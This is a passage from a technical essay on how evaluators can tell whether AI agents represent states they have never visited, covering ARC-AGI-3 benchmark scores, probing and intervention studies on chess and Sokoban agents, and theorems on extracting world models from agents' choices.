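Brown and Young's agents already knew how to move through a maze, but ARC-AGI-3, the latest test from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an agent games whose rules and goals are new to it. The foundation released 135 of these games in March 2026, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions had solved them all. At each step, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our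 Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It must find out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. It must then use what it learns in harder levels (ARC Prize, 2026).

The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs. The Decoder gives the formula as

( human actions / AI actions )²

with a maximum of 1 per level. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where this player needed 10 gets only 1%. A total score can therefore mean different things. An agent could score 62.7% by solving every level with about 26% more actions than the human player, or by matching that player on levels that make up 62.7% of the weight and failing all the others.

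Scores rose very quickly. The best verified score at the release was about 0.5%, according to Zeng and colleagues, although The Decoder's first report gave 0.37%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives those the foundation released on 4 December.

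| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at release | about 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

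Within months, newer results showed that the March scores did not prove such models can't handle unfamiliar games, though it is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were by then. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Opus 5 gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a Witness game built from common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, with a less familiar combination of rules, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

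People can also supply the answers through the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and manages its memory. With a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mostly reflects what the programmer knew about the game, so ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard.

### Learned before the test or during it

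A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that the model already knew how to act in states it had never visited. Every game begins in a new state, but after a hundred moves the agent may have visited a hundred states of that game, and it can use what happened in them to choose its next move. Its weights don't change during play, so it keeps what it learns about the game in the text it carries from move to move.

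The last two columns of the table compare GPT-6 Astra's scores at the same reasoning effort. It scored 62.7% when it kept only the notes it chose to write and 98.6% when the harness preserved its reasoning and condensed longer histories. Both runs used the same weights, including any answers stored in them before the game, so the difference came from how much of the game the model could retain and reuse.

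OpenAI had made the same argument in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 7.8% when the official harness deleted its reasoning after every move. It scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two figures probably come from different games. Zeng and colleagues give the model 13.33% on the public games. OpenAI's 38.3% is close to three times that, which is still a large improvement and would explain "tripled" in OpenAI's title.

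To find out what an agent represented before it reached a new state, an evaluator should look at its first action there and clear its memory before testing the next state. Weltevrede and colleagues use a version of this called zero-shot transfer, in which the agent gets no time to adapt to the test tasks. To find out how well an agent learns, the evaluator should let it keep its memory and compare early moves with later ones. If an agent walks into three dead ends in a new maze and then goes straight to the exit on its second attempt, it started without a map of the maze and learned something like one during the first attempt.

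Witness shows why the first action is informative. Opus 5 stated one game's rules before making a move, so it must have inferred them from the opening picture and similar games in its training, rather than from the results of its own actions.

### What success and failure show

If an agent does well in states that training could not have produced, it can't have stored a separate answer for each of them. But it may have relied on a feature that happens to coincide with the right answer in the test states. The CoinRun agents would have passed on any number of new levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The tic-tac-toe program that always takes the centre square would pass on any set of new boards where the centre is the best move.

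An evaluator can catch a shortcut by testing the agent on pairs of new states that look almost the same but require different actions. For example, two boards might differ by a single X, with the best move being the centre on one and a corner on the other. An agent with a fixed response gets exactly one board in each pair right. An agent that picks at random between the two moves gets both boards right in a quarter of the pairs, and has about one chance in a million of doing so ten times in a row. If the agent gets all ten pairs right, something in it must respond to the position of that X or to a feature that changes with it. The evaluator should vary everything else independently, as exploration did with colour on the cross. Even then, the test only excludes shortcuts that someone has thought of.

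A failure can also have several causes. Before attributing it to the agent, the evaluator should check that some agent can succeed in the state, as Witty and colleagues did by training on each altered game. She should also check that the agent was pursuing the goal she had in mind and that the test software wasn't deleting information it needed. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was a poor measure of how well the model could learn a new game. If these checks find no other cause, the agent doesn't reliably choose a suitable action in that state. It may confuse the state with another one, or it may distinguish the two but misuse the distinction in its later layers. The evaluator needs evidence from inside the network to tell which happened.

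All these tests begin by putting the agent in the unvisited state, so an agent that can represent the green room only after walking into it will do just as well as one that could already represent it from the corridor.

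## Look inside the network

To find out whether an agent can represent the green room from the corridor, an evaluator has to examine the agent's network while the agent is still in the corridor. She can record the network's activity, which is the set of numbers its units produce for a given input, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a given fact from that activity. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that researchers train the probe only after they have finished training the agent and frozen its weights. The probe therefore only measures the network, and the agent never uses it.

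### From decoding to intervention

A probe needs examples in which the fact varies, and a single corridor with a single green room provides none. Suppose instead that an agent has trained in thousands of mazes. Each has a corridor with a room at either end, and one of the rooms contains a button. A mark at the entrance shows which room, but the agent can no longer see the mark when it reaches the junction. The evaluator switches learning off, runs the agent through many mazes, and records the network's activity at the junction along with the correct answer, "left" or "right".

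The usual probe is linear. It gives each answer k a score

score_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activities and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins. Researchers keep probes this simple because a more powerful one might work out the answer for itself.

Even a linear probe needs controls. The evaluator can train the same kind of probe on the agent's input at the junction, and on the activity of an untrained network of the same design. If either of these probes is as accurate, the agent's training did not produce the information. She should also test the original probe in mazes that are new to both the agent and the probe, because an agent that trained in a maze may have learned the button's location by finding it, and a probe that trained on a maze may have memorised the answer.

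Suppose the probe is right in 95% of new mazes and both controls are right in half. The agent's activity at the junction then carries information about a room it has never visited. But the agent may not use this information. If every later layer gives zero weight to the units that carry it, a probe can still decode it just as accurately, but setting those units to zero would not change the agent's behavior.

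The last step is therefore to change the activity and see whether the agent's action changes as predicted. In mazes where the button is on the right, the evaluator adds the probe's weights for "left":

g′ = g + w_left

This raises the probe's score for "left" by w_left · w_left, which is always positive. The probe's reading will therefore shift whether or not the agent uses the information, so only the agent's behaviour counts as evidence. If the agent turns left, it probably uses the information. A large enough disturbance can change any network's behaviour, so she should also check that random changes of the same size don't make the agent turn left as often.

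*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* describes experiments of this kind on a network that predicts legal moves in a board game. When researchers altered the network's activity to encode a different board, its predicted moves shifted to fit that board. They also tested boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. If the training games were all legal, the network had never been given these boards. The experiment is good evidence that later layers can use a representation of an unvisited state. It is weaker evidence that the network would form one unaided, because the researchers put the representation there themselves.

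The same network also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing. It tends to represent a square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, so someone who probed only for colour might wrongly conclude that it had no representation of the board.

### Networks trained only to predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used probes to test whether a network represented states it could not observe directly. They used two tasks that other researchers had given to mice. In both, the animal smells an odour, and any reward, a drop of liquid, arrives 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always arrives in Task 1, but in Task 2 it fails to arrive on 10% of trials, without any signal. In Task 2, an animal that has smelled the odour and received nothing therefore can't observe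 whether a reward is still coming.

The researchers divided time into steps of 0.2 seconds and the task into 25 states, 14 for the time since an odour and 11 for the wait before the next one. The belief state is therefore a list of 25 probabilities. In Task 2, the probability that no reward is coming is 10% when the odour appears. It rises to about 21% after two seconds without a reward, and to 100% after 2.8 seconds.

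For each task, Hennig and colleagues trained 12 recurrent networks with 50 units each. Recurrent networks carry activity over from one step to the next, which gives them a memory. The networks received only the odour and reward signals, and learned by temporal differences to output a single number, the discounted future reward. Their training did not use the 25 probabilities.

The researchers then fitted weighted sums of the units to the belief state and tested them on new trials. On average, these sums accounted for 61% of the variation in the belief state in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2. Another decoder, trained to identify the true state, performed nearly as well as possible. At this size, the networks carried much, but not all, of the information in a belief state.

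The same measurements on the networks before training gave 38% and 41%. An evaluator who had probed only the trained networks would have wrongly concluded that training produced information that was largely present beforehand. A random recurrent network responds to each odour with a pattern of activity that changes over time, so a probe can use the pattern to estimate how long ago the odour appeared. Hennig and colleagues also built networks with carefully chosen random starting weights and trained only the final step from activity to value. Some of these networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and probes could also read belief states from them.

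Changes in activity over time distinguished the networks better than decoding did. After an odour with no reward, the belief state in Task 2 returns to its resting value, "waiting for the next odour", within 15 steps. In the best of the networks with random internal weights, activity took about 200 steps to settle after either an odour or a reward. Every fully trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as the belief state does.

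Networks with only two units learned to predict reward accurately, but their activity resembled the belief state much less than that of larger networks. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even though one carries far more information about the hidden state, and testing only their predictions would not reveal this difference.

In this study, the probe read the hidden state the network was currently in, not one it might enter later. The networks had met most of these states in training, but those trained on Task 1 had never had a trial without a reward. When given one, most of them eventually returned to their resting pattern of activity, though always more slowly than the networks trained on Task 2, and at rates that varied more between networks. Two had an additional resting pattern, in which they could remain as if still waiting for the reward. None of these responses was wrong,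 because the rules of Task 1 don't define what to expect after 2.8 seconds without a reward. As with the four learners and cell 2, the training data didn't determine the response, and each network responded differently.

Hennig and colleagues did not alter the networks' activity, so the evidence that the networks used this information is indirect. The networks also did not choose actions. The researchers suggest that an agent whose policy explores only part of its environment may have difficulty learning belief-like information about the rest, which would include most unvisited states.

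"Belief" here is only a technical term for a list of probabilities. A weighted sum of the network's units approximates that list, but this does not show that the network takes anything to be true.

### Moves that have not happened yet

Chess can be used to test whether a network represents positions that are not on the board, because the best move often depends on a position two or more moves ahead. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move without the search, in a single pass through its 15 layers. Researchers have studied whether the network looks ahead when it chooses moves this way.

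*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, used activation patching. They took a puzzle with one clearly best line of play and made a second version with a small change, such as an extra piece, that affected the network's choice. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activity for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run. If this made the correct move much less likely, the activity on that square mattered to the network's choice.

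One of the most important squares was the target of the third move, where the player's next piece would land after the opponent had replied. Copying activity on most other squares had much smaller effects. Probes could also predict the third move from the network's activity. Cutting a single connection that carried information from the third move's target square to the first's made the network less likely to choose the correct move. Together these results are much stronger evidence than the probe results alone.

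*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the search for look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves and found evidence for both, with the seventh apparently near the limit. It also found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. The effects depended heavily on the type of puzzle, so they do not show that the network looks ahead to the same depth in every position.

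These studies mainly examined puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at ones it got wrong. They passed each layer's activity through the part of the network that normally produces the final move, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. Often a middle layer gave the winning move, but the final layer gave another. Using the earlier study's criteria for puzzles that require looking ahead, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

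Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could still read the later moves, and patching and cutting connections had effects similar to those in solved puzzles, but somewhat smaller. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

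Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play in the late layers. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract this preference, it found the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. This is good evidence that the preference contributes to the failures, but weaker evidence about look-ahead, because a general push towards aggressive play would probably help when most of the winning lines involve sacrifices.

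In CoinRun, agents ran past a coin whose position they might still have represented. The forgotten puzzles are a documented case of what may have happened there.

The positions these studies decoded were not yet on the board, since the third move had not been played. Leela had probably never visited them in training either. The puzzles came from Lichess, a website where people play chess, whereas Leela trained on games against itself, and few middle-game positions are likely to recur exactly. A position from a human game could still arise in self-play, so only the training record could confirm that a particular puzzle, or the positions that follow it, were new to Leela.

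### Future pushes in Sokoban

Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, offers a cleaner test of novelty. A state consists of the whole board, including its walls, so if a level's wall layout never appeared in training, every state in that level is unvisited.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent. It trained for 250 million steps on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on an 8-by-8 grid, and solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

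Their main probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and if so, in which direction. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. The probe's input was only the 32 numbers for that square, so it had 160 weights. A similar probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square.

Most squares have no further pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each answer with F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. In the middle layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. The same probe applied to the raw contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the probes read a patch of 3 by 3 squares, they scored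 0.93 to 0.94 on the network and 0.40 to 0.42 on the raw board.

This control is easier to beat than an untrained network would be, because a small patch of the board doesn't show where the distant boxes and targets are. The comparison shows that the network brings information from across the board to each square. Probes at different stages of training also showed that the future moves became easier to read as the agent got better at using extra time before its first move, which suggests that the information is related to how the agent plays.

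Bush and colleagues trained the probes on episodes from the agent's training levels and tested them on a separate set of levels, which were new to both the agent and the probes. The pushes had not happened yet, so the agent had never visited the states they would lead to. This makes the evidence more relevant to unvisited states than the chess results. But these future states were fairly close to the agent's present state, since the agent could see the whole board and only its own position and those of the boxes would change. Decoding a future push on such a board is easier than decoding the contents of a room out of sight.

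To check that the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own route and another 200 to test the route of a box.

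| Altered layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights of the same size as the probe's still diverted the agent's route in about three levels in ten, with large differences between random sets. The 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own. The third-layer results are much harder to explain as general disruption.

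The activity on a square might be only a standing instruction, such as "if a box gets here, push it right", and not represent a future state. Such an instruction could change the agent's route just as effectively. But the way the activity develops is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, they decoded its future moves more accurately, although nothing on the board had changed. In several examples, the activity first marked a route that could not work and then replaced it with a longer one that could.

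Another set of 200 levels tested this more directly. In each, the obvious first push would block a corridor that the agent needed later. The agent solved none of them when it acted immediately, but the vast majority when it had to stand still first. Adding the probe's weights to the network's activity also let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, without the extra time. Whatever the activity represents, it seems to depend on where a push would leave the agent several moves later.

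Bush and colleagues also tried kinds of levels that never occurred in training. In some, the agent was not on the board, yet the probe still decoded routes connecting boxes to targets. In some of these levels the routes disappeared after a while, which the researchers cannot explain. Other levels had five or six boxes. When the researchers removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the decoded route changed in three of the five examples they show. The agent had certainly never visited these states, but the examples come from hand-built levels, so they don't indicate how often the agent adapts to such changes.

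### How the routes form

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the future moves of a closely related Sokoban agent without a probe. The agent's network has 96 channels, each with one number for every square. Fifty-nine of these channels mark the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction. A high number in a "right" channel means a box reaching that square will go right.

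When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing what was stored in a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The agent therefore depends heavily on information about future moves that it carries from one step to the next.

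The researchers also changed channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the channels that mark future box movements, and in 99.7% for a group of channels that carries only the agent's next action. A channel that holds the next action can control behaviour almost perfectly without containing anything about what comes later, so the higher figure is not better evidence that the agent represents absent states.

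The routes form through the weights connecting the path channels. Some weights extend a route by one square in its current direction, while others turn it. The routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they meet. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few squares so that another route can replace it. Conflicting routes suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

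According to Taufeeque and colleagues, these weights encode how each action changes a position and are therefore part of a learned transition model. The network applies the same weights at every square, so it can build a route through a layout the agent has never seen. This further weakens the standing-instruction objection, because the network computes where one push leads before it marks the next. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but the researchers found similar channels and weights in four others.

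The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. It solved a 40-by-40 level only after the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which kept the longer routes stable. The rule it had learned for extending routes therefore still applied on a much larger board, but the agent needed this adjustment to hold the whole route in its activity.

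## Check whether the agent has a model that reaches unvisited states

The Sokoban agent's weights came to encode how a push moves a box, although nobody designed its network to contain a model. A model-based agent has one by design, so that model is an obvious place for an evaluator to look for representations of states the agent is not in.

Researchers often call such a component a world model, but they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that it covers video generators, learned simulators and predictors of next states, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. On that last usage, almost any trained agent would have a world model. The narrower, more useful question here is whether something in the agent predicts the next state from a given state and action, and whether it still does so for states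 the agent has never visited.

### One prediction at a time

Suppose the agent in the six-cell row can also move left. During training it moved left from cells 4, 5 and 6 but never from cell 3, so it still has not visited cells 1 and 2. From these moves it learns a model in which "left" lowers the cell number by one.

The agent now stands in cell 5. It gives its model the input "cell 5, left" and gets cell 4. It feeds that prediction back in with another "left" and gets cell 3, then does so again and gets cell 2. Researchers call such a chain of predictions an imagined rollout. To compare rollouts, the agent adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the end point:

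r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹r̂ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ v̂(ŝₖ)

Here k is the number of imagined steps, ŝₖ is the last predicted state, and the hats mark predictions. The straight line from the earlier example gives cell 2 a value of 0.634, so three moves to the left score 0.9³ × 0.634, or 0.46. Two moves to the right lead out of cell 6 and score 0.9. The agent therefore goes right, having evaluated and rejected cell 2 without visiting it.

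This is the third ability distinguished at the start, representing a state while in a different one. It depends on the form of the model, just as the value of cell 2 depended on the form of the value function. A model that counts what followed each action, like Dyna's, stops at cell 3 because it has no counts for moving left from there. The subtracting model never stops, so after cell 1 it predicts cell 0, which doesn't exist, and the straight-line value function gives cell 0 a value of 0.453. The rollout doesn't distinguish real cells the agent has never visited from cells that don't exist. The subtracting model also predicts an ordinary cell 2 even if that cell contains a trap.

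### Given rules and learned models

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, searches through future positions using rules that its programmers supplied. These rules give the correct position after each move, even if the program has never visited that position, but the program can still misjudge how good the position is. As with TD-Gammon, whether the agent represents an unvisited position depends on whether the rules count as part of the agent.

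MuZero, its successor, has to learn the equivalent of the rules. One network turns the current board or screen into an internal code. A second takes a code and an action and produces the next code and a predicted reward. A third estimates the value of a code and suggests moves. The search runs entirely on these codes. MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the current position but not for imagined ones, so its search can follow illegal moves. Because training never compares the codes with real positions, it is unclear whether a code three moves ahead represents a particular board or only how promising the situation is.

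Dreamer, a family of agents by Hafner and colleagues, also predicts internal codes, but it trains them partly by reconstructing the images the agent saw, so they depend on more than reward. Starting from recorded situations, it uses its model to generate rollouts of about 15 steps and trains its policy on them. When Dreamer acts, the policy chooses actions without a search. So Dreamer may generate an unvisited state during training but not while playing. An evaluator who asks whether the agent represents absent states has to specify whether she means during training or during play. She also needs to include generated states when she lists what shaped the policy, because the policy may have trained on predictions of a room the agent never entered.

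### How errors grow

A rollout uses its own predictions as inputs, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Suppose numbers describe the state, nothing is random, and eₖ is the distance between the imagined and the real state after k steps. Then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

where ε is the largest error the model makes in a single step, and L is the most by which the real world can magnify a difference between two states in one step. With ε at 0.01, the error after 20 steps is at most 0.09 if L is 0.9, 0.2 if L is 1, and 6.3 if L is 1.3. An equally good one-step model can therefore be reliable for a long rollout in one world and useless in another.

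The inequality also explains why unvisited states are so much harder to predict. The single-step error ε has to stay small at the imagined states, but training keeps it small only where there are data. Once an untried action or accumulated drift takes the rollout outside the data, ε can exceed 0.01.

Planning tends to select routes whose rewards the model overestimates. Suppose an agent compares 100 routes, none of which leads to a reward, and its model has a 2% chance of wrongly predicting a reward on each, independently of the others. The chance that the model predicts a reward on at least one route is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, and if it does, the planner will choose such a route. Q-learning selects overestimates in the same way when it takes the maximum over actions.

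*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how gaps in a model affect planning. Its agents learned by random walks, then planned with a model built from the recorded steps. Where a transition was missing from the record, the researchers gave every possible next state the same probability. In a maze of 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions where the model had passed an accuracy check, and a pen and some paper at transitions where it had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the shortest route, but when it had to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Although this example doesn't measure how errors grow with each step, it shows that one agent can plan well or badly in the same maze, depending on where the plan leads.

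An entry in such a model is therefore no proof of experience, any more than the optimistic values in the grid world were.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Many agents have no component labelled a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned one anyway, and that an evaluator can extract it by observing the agent's choices.

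Their theorem makes assumptions about the world and about the agent. The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, the agent sees the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. That last condition already excludes a trap that ends the episode for good. The agent receives a goal and acts on it without randomness. A goal consists of sub-goals such as "take this action now", "be in this state next" or "reach this state eventually", put in sequence or offered as alternatives. The depth n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy

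P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable P(success)

for every goal up to depth n. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice contains information about which is more likely to work. The proof turns this into a measurement. Suppose pressing the button in the green room opens a hatch back to the corridor with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise does nothing. The agent is in the corridor, and the evaluator offers it two ways to succeed in ten presses:

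- step left first, and then have the hatch open at most r times
- step right first, and then have it open more than r times

The first step only commits the agent to one of the two bets. The step itself carries no penalty, because the agent can always come back from it.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | Right |
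| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | Right |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | Left |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at r = 7. It would do so only if the hatch opened with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the evaluator learns the probability to within a tenth. With 100 presses, the same method narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704. An imperfect agent's switch locates the probability less precisely. If δ is 0.4, the agent may bet either way at r = 7, because the worse bet's chance of winning, 0.383, is more than 60% of the better bet's, 0.617. It must still step right at 6 and left at 8.

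For a transition with true probability P, the theorem bounds the error of the extracted estimate by

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P at 0.7, n at 100 and δ at 0.1, the bound is 0.069. For any δ below 1, it approaches zero as the goals get deeper, so even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate model if it fails no more often on very deep goals. For a rare transition with a probability of 0.001, however, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the assumptions at this depth without representing that the transition can happen, and an unvisited state may well lie beyond such a transition.

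Depth also matters because nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next step, as Richens and colleagues prove. Such an agent can choose the action most likely to work without knowing how likely it is to work.

An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, with agents trained on random wandering. Agents trained for longer could handle deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, yet the average error was still low and shrank as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals. But 20 states is very few, and the average error can be low even when the error for one unvisited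 state is large.

The procedure is well suited to studying unvisited states because the agent never has to enter the green room. The evaluator reads the agent's answer from its first step in the corridor, whereas most of the behavioural tests began by putting the agent in the new state.

The theorem can't establish that an agent has a correct model of a room it has never entered. It assumes that the agent is competent at goals involving that room, and the evaluator doesn't know whether an agent without any experience of the hatch is competent at such goals.

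### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents whose choices involve chance, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, even though its choices carry no information about the hatch. Below the limit, an agent still has to favour the better bet when the difference between the bets is large. The bound is weaker than the original one for deterministic agents. For goals with 100 presses, P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, it is 0.074 instead of 0.048.

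Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for deterministic agents. The evaluator can ask whether the agent would rather bet on the hatch opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. If the hatch opens with probability 0.7, three openings in a row (0.343) are more likely than one failure (0.3), but four (0.240) are not. The evaluator can use a series of such comparisons to estimate the probability, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

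The second extension covers agents that see only part of the state. It applies even if every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. Cifuentes explains that this is because the goals refer to true states and there is no time limit. After its first step, the agent can move at random and will eventually have pressed the button ten times without noticing. Only the first decision requires intelligence, because the agent must pick the likelier bet. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem without being able to recognise the green room while in it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in such a world could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

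*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) takes a different approach to partial observation, considering agents that do well on average over a range of bets about future observations. If two histories require different predictions but the agent's memory does not distinguish them, the agent must lose some of those bets. This result is closer to what one would want from a representation because it concerns the agent's own memory. An evaluator can recover the full predictions from bets with adjustable thresholds, but generally not from fair bets. Because the requirement applies to average performance, confusing a situation that the bets seldom involve lowers the agent's performance very little.

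### Competence in some places only

Lu and colleagues object that no realistic agent is competent everywhere. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal agent that chooses actions from its current state alone will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that achieves 99% of the best possible success rate on one sub-goal achieves only 37% of it when it must repeat that sub-goal 100 times, and less than 1% after 500.

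This undercuts the more ambitious reading of the original theorem, in which the failure rate stays constant while the goals get deeper and deeper until the model is perfect. It doesn't refute the theorem itself, which gives a result for a fixed depth and failure rate.

Their alternative is to check one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a set of bets about the hatch alone, we can work out the hatch's probability from its choices, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. The guarantee is also tighter, with an error of at most 0.67% in one comparison at depth 100, where the original bound allows 5.31%. They also prove that behaviour is a poor guide to the agent's model outside the checked transitions. If an agent handles some set of goals badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent, so we can't tell from its choices alone whether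 it has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one.

In their experiments, the transitions that passed the check had much smaller errors than the rest. Much of that difference comes from the check itself, which accepts a transition only if the true probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the check needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, and suggest getting it from a simulator or logged data. An evaluator can therefore use the method on states the agent has never visited only with a simulator or with data someone else collected there. The agents also planned with explicit models, so the results show that the procedure can find a model that researchers built in, but they don't show that model-free agents form models.

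### Recoverable is not yet represented

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) say that their theorem in *General agents need world models* concerns a model encoded in the policy. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. They write that general agents "are" world models in the published version and "contain" world models in the other version.

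An agent could have a long list, worked out by someone else, that pairs each bet about the hatch with the correct first step. The evaluator could extract the figure of 0.7 from this agent's choices just as easily, yet no part of the agent holds a probability for the hatch or predicts what a press will do. The information is present only in the sense that it can be calculated from the list, as the average speed of a train can be calculated from a timetable.

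The best reply is that no such list could be long enough. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles nearly all of them must compute its answers from something far more compact, most obviously the transition probabilities. This is a good reason to expect a truly general agent to contain a model. It is a weaker reason to expect that model to cover any particular transition, because the proof uses only about n goals for each one, and a list of that length is easy to store.

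Evidence from inside the network could decide between the two. If a single internal quantity represents the hatch's probability, changing it should shift the agent's choices on every goal that involves the hatch. If the agent has a separate answer for each goal, changing one will not affect the others. Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments risk circularity, because requiring the agent to respond consistently to a changed model comes close to assuming that it has one. That objection would be fair if researchers took the consistency for granted, but the Sokoban experiments tested for it and could have failed to find it.

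A second gap is between the world's probabilities and the agent's own. The theorem recovers the world's probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds. For an unvisited state, the more interesting model is often a false one, such as the expectation that the green button works like the blue one. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't establish that one exists. Without some such requirement, it is too easy to attribute models to agents. Richens and colleagues point out that some set of beliefs and preferences will fit even an agent that acts purely at random.

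### Possibilities the agent never realises

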